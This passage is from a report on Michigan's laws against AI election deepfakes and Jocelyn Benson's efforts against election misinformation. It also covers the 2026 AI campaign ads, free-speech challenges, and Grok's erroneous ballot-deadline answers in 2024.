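The department's reading is hard to reconcile with the text. The section refers to "a candidate for federal, state, or local office in this state" and to "any election to federal, state, or local office." The first phrase would be partly pointless if "candidate" always excluded people running for Congress, and the second doesn't use the word "candidate." Bridge Michigan reported that legislators had intended to include federal campaigns, and Elias Law Group also read the law as covering them. The department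 might have a better argument under federal campaign finance law, which overrides many state rules on federal elections.

The result is awkward for Benson, who had told the 2023 briefing that states needed their own laws because Congress could protect only federal candidates. Congress then passed no law on election deepfakes, and her department decided that the state's disclosure law did not bind federal candidates. The deepfake law is separate and expressly covers federal elections, so the department's definition does not limit it.

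The deepfake law came closest to being tested before a special state Senate primary on February 3, 2026. Unlabeled AI videos falsely showed Jason Tunney, a married Republican candidate from Saginaw, kissing another man, and linked him to a transgender group with a mocking name. Michigan News Source reported that the attorney general's office had no open investigation, though Tunney said the state police were looking into the videos. His three Republican opponents denied involvement.

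Tunney later sued a right-wing personality for $150,000 over damage to his reputation, according to MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit*. The deepfake law provides for injunctions and legal costs but not damages, so he would need another legal basis for that claim.

Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that candidates in other states were also turning to lawyers. In Texas, a Democrat running for lieutenant governor filed a criminal complaint over AI advertisements that showed her in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas." The Texas ban covers only the 30 days before an election, and she argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Michigan's 90-day period largely avoids that dispute.

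### AI advertisements attacking Benson

Bridge Michigan reported that Nesbitt's campaign released three fully AI-generated advertisements against Benson in June 2026, all with the required notices. In one, the Statue of Liberty came to life and appeared to crush two left-wing politicians who were helping Benson win. In another, an AI-generated Nesbitt drove a tractor through what looked like a Benson fundraiser and then through a cake iced with the words "Fraud, Fraud & Abuse."

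An AI campaign video that Nesbitt posted on June 9 showed Benson, Whitmer and other Democrats being attacked, and ended with Whitmer about to be run over by a tractor. Days earlier, federal prosecutors had charged a man with threatening to kill Whitmer. The state Democratic Party called the video "disgusting." Nesbitt replied that "the only thing getting run over here is the Whitmer legacy" (Dailey, 2026, *Nesbitt AI campaign video showing Whitmer and other top Dems getting attacked*). He left the race later that month, after Trump endorsed John James.

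Perry Johnson, another Republican candidate for governor, used Benson's likeness for a joke in a six-minute online video. An AI-generated Johnson chased James across a golf course, tackled him and pulled off his face, which was a mask with Benson underneath. In another AI video, Johnson accused her of benefiting from data centers through her husband's ties to the industry.

Hardly anyone would have taken the tractor or the mask for real footage. Tsernoglou told Michigan Public (2026) that she had worried about fakes that tricked voters into thinking a candidate had said or done something, but the station found that Michigan was mostly getting exaggerated satire. Nesbitt's tractor video raised a different problem for Tsernoglou because it worried people even though it carried a notice. She told Bridge Michigan that the sponsors had not considered AI advertisements that might incite political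 violence, and that she would want to look at the law again. Benson had warned for years about threats to officials, but a rule against deception does little about a violent image that viewers know is fake.

These advertisements also exposed a conflict in Benson's position, because her department enforced the disclosure law while she was running for governor. If Nesbitt had left out the notices, any complaint would have gone to her own staff. He included them, so the conflict remained theoretical where AI was concerned.

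This actually happened in a different campaign finance dispute. On October 23, 2026, the Michigan Democratic Party filed a complaint with the department's Bureau of Elections against James, by then Benson's opponent. It accused his campaign of accepting $1.8 million in television advertising from the state Republican Party, far above the legal limit. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan Dems file campaign finance complaint over James TV ad* that the James campaign called this a "scare tactic," criticizing the Democrats' motives rather than Benson's role.

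May had said in July that the bureau investigates every complaint "in accordance with its interpretation of the law." This promise of equal treatment doesn't remove the conflict. States Newsroom reported that a complaint against the secretary of state goes to the attorney general, but that the act then provides no way to settle the case or impose a civil fine.

### The free speech objection

The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including much that is false. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan struck down an Ohio ban on false statements about candidates. A challenger to Michigan's deepfake law could argue that it is much the same kind of ban, limited to one technology, and that candidates should answer a false video with the truth instead of a prosecution.

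Several courts have been receptive to such arguments. In 2025 a court blocked much of a California law against materially deceptive election content on First Amendment grounds, according to MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reported that a similar law in Hawaii was also struck down. A separate California law required social media companies to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, but the judge rejected it under Section 230, according to the Denver Gazette's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Michigan's laws are less vulnerable to a Section 230 challenge because they mainly target the people who make and spread the material.

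Minnesota's ban has survived so far, although it is stricter than Michigan's and applies even to labeled deepfakes, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. On February 9, 2026, the federal appeals court for the region refused to suspend the ban because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. Moreno's *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* (2026) explained that the other challenger, a political commentator, lacked standing (the right to bring the case). In December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social media company, lost an early ruling on standing, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025). None of these rulings settled whether a state may ban political deepfakes, so they offer Michigan little reassurance.

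Supporters of Michigan's approach argue that it mostly requires disclosure and leaves campaigns free to speak. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that testified for the bills, called the law "really strong" compared with other states'. She also said the First Amendment leaves only "certain measured ways" to deal with political deepfakes, and that satire and parody remain protected.

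Her answer fits the disclosure law better than the deepfake law. The disclosure law explicitly exempts satire and imposes small civil fines. The deepfake law has no such exemption, so a parodist has to rely on the test of what a reasonable viewer would believe, and could be jailed for misjudging it. The deepfake law's strict tests of knowledge and intent would help the state defend it but also make it harder to enforce.

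Labels also have a practical weakness. Walker recounted that Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that AI attack ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake.

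## Preparing Michigan for AI deception in 2024, and her positions since

In an August 2024 interview, WKAR's *Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson talks poll worker safety*, Benson said she hoped the new laws would deter people, but she put more faith in "the power of voters to reject misinformation" once they knew the facts. At the October 2023 briefing, she had argued that officials should answer chaos, confusion and fear with "confidence, clarity, and certainty," according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. Her department's preparations for 2024 mostly followed this approach. They addressed false information and threats of every kind, and AI was only one part of that work.

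### Exercises with clerks and police

In April 2024 Benson traveled around Michigan for tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an invented emergency. The Committee for Safe and Secure Elections, a national group of election and law enforcement specialists, planned sessions in Detroit, Grand Rapids, Lansing, Traverse City and Marquette, according to the Washington Examiner's *Michigan election officials run 'tabletop exercises' to prepare for nightmare scenarios*. Tina Barton, a former clerk of Rochester Hills, helped lead the training. A month earlier Benson had told the Senate about a voicemail in which a caller said Barton deserved a knife to the throat.

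Clerks and police rehearsed what to do if people tried to keep voters from the polls, interfered with election procedures or became violent. Benson wanted them to find gaps in what each office knew and to settle how they would reach one another, according to WGVU's *Election staff, law enforcement practice emergency election scenarios*. Michigan had already seen such a disruption in 2022, when a bomb threat closed a polling place after a poll worker found a suspicious backpack. 9&10 News' *Security exercise conducted in Traverse City* (2024) reported that Benson took part in several exercises that week and would continue into the next.

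Benson said the exercises also prepared clerks, police and first responders to stop the effects of AI from spreading, according to Democracy Docket's *AI's Impact on Elections*. But the scenarios WGVU described were mostly physical. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, ran exercises that involved more AI. In one for journalists, according to States Newsroom, an email arrived partway through saying that a get-out-the-vote campaign's chatbot was giving voters wrong information. Fontes also commissioned deepfakes of himself, including one in which he spoke fluent German, a language he doesn't know.

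Benson said the Michigan exercises had produced the idea for the polling place "panic button," which would let poll workers text the police and other partners at once, according to MIRS's *Benson Launching Panic Button Pilot For '24 Election Worker Safety* (2024). Her department could install it only where local clerks agreed. The button was meant for armed threats rather than deepfakes, but quick contact with the police would also help a clerk check a false report of violence.

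The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, held five exercises on AI in five states that spring and summer. Its recommendations overlapped with Benson's approach. The center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) advised officials to build relationships with the police before an emergency, strengthen and centralize their contacts with technology platforms, and include judges in their planning.

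### The work with Arizona and Minnesota

Benson, Fontes and Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, led a joint effort on AI through the NewDEAL Forum, a network of progressive state and local officials. All three are Democrats. In March 2024 the forum published *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, a paper advising election officials. It recommended new state laws, rules for chatbots, limits on mass challenges to voter registrations, exercises, rapid responses to false material and public information campaigns. A NewDEAL poll in Arizona the next month found that only 41 percent of respondents knew anything about AI and elections, Democracy Docket reported.

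The forum's model for a rapid response was an alert Fontes had set up in Arizona to tell voters and journalists about misleading AI material as soon as his office identified it. Benson told WKAR that Michigan had "clear lines of communication" between her office, the police, clerks and poll workers, though she was talking mainly about threats. For false information, Michigan relied more on its messengers and on reports from the public.

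The forum recommended that deepfake laws cover convincing fakes made without AI, exempt satire and give candidates a fast way to obtain an injunction. Michigan's law, passed four months earlier, lacked all three provisions.

### Trusted messengers

In November 2023, Benson told Detroit's city council that her office had launched a statewide Voter Confidence Council and 10 local committees, including one for Detroit. Starting in January, the committees were to give community leaders material on early voting and spotting misinformation to pass on, according to Rahal (2023), in *Benson warns Detroit City Council of 'deceitful tactics'*. Voters who distrust the state government may still believe community leaders such as pastors or employers.

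She convened the council on January 25, 2024, and said it included leaders from religion, sports, labor, business and education. Michigan News Source complained that her office had not answered its questions about who the members were, and that it could find no details on the department's website. The complaint was fair, because people can't easily judge whether a group of messengers is nonpartisan without knowing who belongs to it.

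The business part of the program was more open. In May, Benson and the Detroit Regional Chamber announced Michigan Business United for Elections. Its members promised to give employees time off to vote, share nonpartisan voting information and encourage employees to serve as poll workers, according to the Michigan Department of State's *Secretary Benson, Detroit Regional Chamber and business leaders launch new coalition* (2024). Benson told a House committee that September that Delta Air Lines and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan had joined. Employers could post a QR code that linked to the state's voting website. In *Across Michigan, These Groups are Trying to Fight Misinformation and Energize Voters* (Wang, 2024), Sandy Baruah, the chamber's chief executive, admitted that this was easier for large companies, because some owners would be reluctant to discuss voting with customers and small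 firms might have no staff to spare.

In July Benson opened the work to the public. People who signed up as Democracy Ambassadors received regular updates, fact sheets and posts to share, according to the Michigan Department of State's *Secretary Benson* (2024).

Independent groups did similar work in communities Benson had worried about. Wang reported that the National Network for Arab American Communities reached voters at mosques and grocery stores and through WhatsApp, the app whose rules Benson had questioned before the Senate. Its director, Rima Meroueh, had seen earlier attempts at deception. In 2020, voters in Dearborn received texts about faulty ballot sensors, purportedly from the "Federal Berue of Investigation," a misspelling that a language model would have corrected.

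The department's announcements described what the messengers would do but did not report whether voters came to believe fewer false claims. Measuring that would have required a survey comparing people the program reached with similar people it did not.

### The address for reporting false claims

In the summer of 2024, state officials publicized an email address, Misinformation@Michigan.gov, where people could report false claims about voting. The Michigan Department of State asked for the date, the time and an example, preferably with an image. It said in a press release that the reports would help keep its Election Fact Center up to date. The Fact Center is a web page that answers common questions and corrects common falsehoods. If several people reported the same rumor, staff could publish a correction.

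On August 16 the Michigan Republican Party announced that it and the Republican National Committee had written to Benson, asking her office to give political opinions, including criticism of the office itself, "breathing room" under the First Amendment. The party's *RNC and MIGOP Call Out Benson's Free Speech Suppression Hotline* (2024) accused her of encouraging people to report family, friends and neighbors.

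The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, made a more careful argument in *Michigan secretary of state flirts with censorship in new honest dialogue plan*. It accepted that officials might act against lies meant to frighten people out of voting. But it objected that Benson had not defined misinformation and had referred residents to Snopes, FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, which it considers biased to the left. It feared that her staff would rebut Republican candidates at public expense, and thought parties and candidates should correct false claims instead.

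The complaint about definitions is disputed, since Michigan News Source's *Nessel on lookout for election misinformation* (2024) reported that the Bureau of Elections had specified what it meant. Publishing a correction is also not censorship. The Mackinac Center quoted two Supreme Court justices on answering false speech with more speech, and a correction on a state website does that. Simon later made the distinction Benson's critics wanted, saying he did not mean disagreement when he referred to misinformation.

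The critics had a stronger argument about official authority. A person may speak less freely knowing that a neighbor can send a screenshot to the state, even if the state does nothing with it. Officials also make mistakes. Attorney General Dana Nessel's voter guide, *Protecting Michigan Voters from AI-Generated Election Misinformation*, warns that a campaign that fails to disclose its use of AI could face jail, although the disclosure law provides only for civil fines.

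The address collected little useful information in its first week. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan election misinformation hotline stuffed with spam* examined 818 pages of messages from August 1 to 7, which included the state primary. Most were notices that somebody had signed the address up for mailing lists. About 25 complaints seemed genuine, which the outlet put at 3 percent of the total, and eight of those concerned the same township candidate. The Mackinac Center publishes the outlet, so the review was not neutral, and one week in August is weak evidence of how the address performed in October. The department didn't respond to the outlet's request for comment on the address's performance. In the fall of 2025, Benson asked voters to use it again.

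### The Grok letter

The clearest case of AI giving Michigan voters false election information in 2024 involved a chatbot rather than a deepfake, and apparently no one was trying to deceive them. Within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race on July 21, people were sharing an answer from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social media platform X. It said the ballot deadline had passed in nine states: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. In fact, all nine still had time to change the presidential candidates on their ballots. Anyone who believed Grok might have concluded that Democrats could not replace Biden there.

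Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and a disclaimer asked them to check its answers, but people posted the answer elsewhere, where it reached millions. Grok kept repeating the error until July 31. On August 5 Benson, Simon and the chief election officials of New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk. Pennsylvania's official, Al Schmidt, is a Republican. They asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). OpenAI had already agreed to do this with ChatGPT.

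Later that month, X changed Grok to tell users to visit Vote.gov, a federal site, before it answered election questions, according to Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*. The five officials accepted this and called both sites trustworthy. Grok still gave its own answer below the link, so the change made errors easier to check but did not prevent them. Fernando also noted that the change did not affect Grok's image generator, which people were using to flood X with fake pictures of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

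Benson had mostly warned about people misusing AI, but in this case the company's own product was at fault. She had this kind of situation in mind when she told senators that Section 230 should not protect AI companies. The letter contained no legal threat. It got results because five states made one specific request that X could easily meet, but the correction and the link both came after the error had spread.

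### What happened in the elections

Harms similar to some of those Benson feared appeared in Michigan in 2024, usually with no sign that AI had caused them. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that in July, Nessel sent a cease-and-desist order to a Republican candidate for Ross Township supervisor, alleging that the candidate had spread false information about a change in polling places. The alleged conduct resembles the hyperlocal disinformation Benson described to the Senate, but the report does not mention AI.

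Harassment continued in August, when somebody twice made false emergency calls to send police to Benson's home, a tactic known as swatting. Both major candidates for Michigan's open US Senate seat were also targets. When WKAR asked Benson whether she had seen AI used to impersonate candidates or officials, she said yes, but then described Iranian interference and gave no example of an impersonation. On Election Day, hoax bomb threats, which don't require AI, reached polling places in several swing states, including Michigan. The FBI said many seemed to come from Russian email domains.

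False claims about the voter rolls also reached a large audience. In October Musk himself wrote that Michigan had more registered voters than citizens eligible to vote, and Benson publicly accused him of spreading disinformation. Nessel puts the figures at 7.2 million active registered voters and 7.9 million citizens of voting age.

At a September hearing where Benson testified, Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, said that a Republican candidate for Congress in Michigan had used AI-generated audio in which Martin Luther King Jr. seemed to endorse him (Rev, *House Committee on Election Integrity*, 2024). King died in 1968, so not many people can have believed the endorsement was real.

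Wider studies found AI less important than many people had expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world that *Wired* magazine had collected in 2024, and found no intention to deceive in half of them. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that similar content would usually have been cheap to make without AI. The News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, found that misleading material made with simpler methods was about seven times as common as AI-generated material in its collection of election falsehoods. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections that year.

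These figures are good evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 election, but weaker evidence about Benson's main worry. Researchers can count pictures and recordings that reach the public, but they rarely see a text sent to one precinct, and they often can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low number.

In the NewDEAL Forum's *Election Reflections* (2025), published in January, Benson said the "proof is in the pudding," citing the 5.7 million people who had voted in Michigan, a turnout of almost 80 percent, and the 3.4 million of them who had voted early. She credited the partnerships with countering misinformation through "actual people" who shared accurate information with those they knew. The turnout shows that false information did not keep huge numbers of voters away, but it can't show that the partnerships were the reason,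 because a close presidential race and nine days of early voting would have raised turnout anyway.

Two of her colleagues were more cautious in the same publication. Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, said states "were not tested nationwide" by AI-generated misinformation on a massive scale. Simon said Minnesota had escaped widespread harassment and cyberattacks, but that he would probably never know whether preparation was the reason. He warned against concluding that the concerns had been overblown.

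AI was more visible in Michigan's 2026 campaigns. Aric Nesbitt's and Perry Johnson's advertisements used it as an ordinary tool of political mockery, while the fake videos of Jason Tunney were closer to what lawmakers had meant to stop. All of this material attacked candidates, and none of it gave voters a false voting date or polling place. It therefore supports the case for the state's laws more than it supports Benson's warnings about voting procedures.

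### Her positions since 2025

Benson kept raising the subject after 2024. In her January 2025 account, she said AI could still "turbo-charge" misinformation and cause voters to disengage, and she linked election lies directly to threats against election workers. When she again called for reports of misinformation that fall, Michigan News Source noted that she had earlier called AI a big threat to election security and spoken of people "hacking the minds of American citizens."

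Her view of the federal government changed more. In her September 2024 testimony, she praised federal officials for coordinating better with states and asked for steady funding for election security. In January 2025, as Trump returned to office, she still wanted federal money but worried that a partisan election policy could deny hundreds of thousands of citizens the vote. Cutbacks at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, followed. By the fall she was resisting a Justice Department request for data from Michigan's voter file, calling the request unlawful and a federal power grab. In February 2026 she told the Detroit Economic Club that the federal government should stay out of Michigan's elections, according to Michigan Public's *Benson says feds should stay out of Michigan elections* (2026).

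These positions are compatible, since a state can want money and warnings about foreign hackers without wanting to hand over its voter file. But they make it harder for federal agencies to give local officials the warnings she had asked for, because that requires some trust between the two sides.

In January 2025, Benson said this was the moment for states to "step up and lead." She was talking about voting rights, but she had made a similar case for state AI laws in 2023. From these arguments, one might infer that she would oppose federal attempts to override those laws. Since winning the governorship, she has emphasized the economy. At a business forum in November 2026, she said she would run Michigan as its "CEO" and promised lower costs and higher wages, according to Lake (2026), in *Michigan's next governor hasn't talked to Trump yet*.
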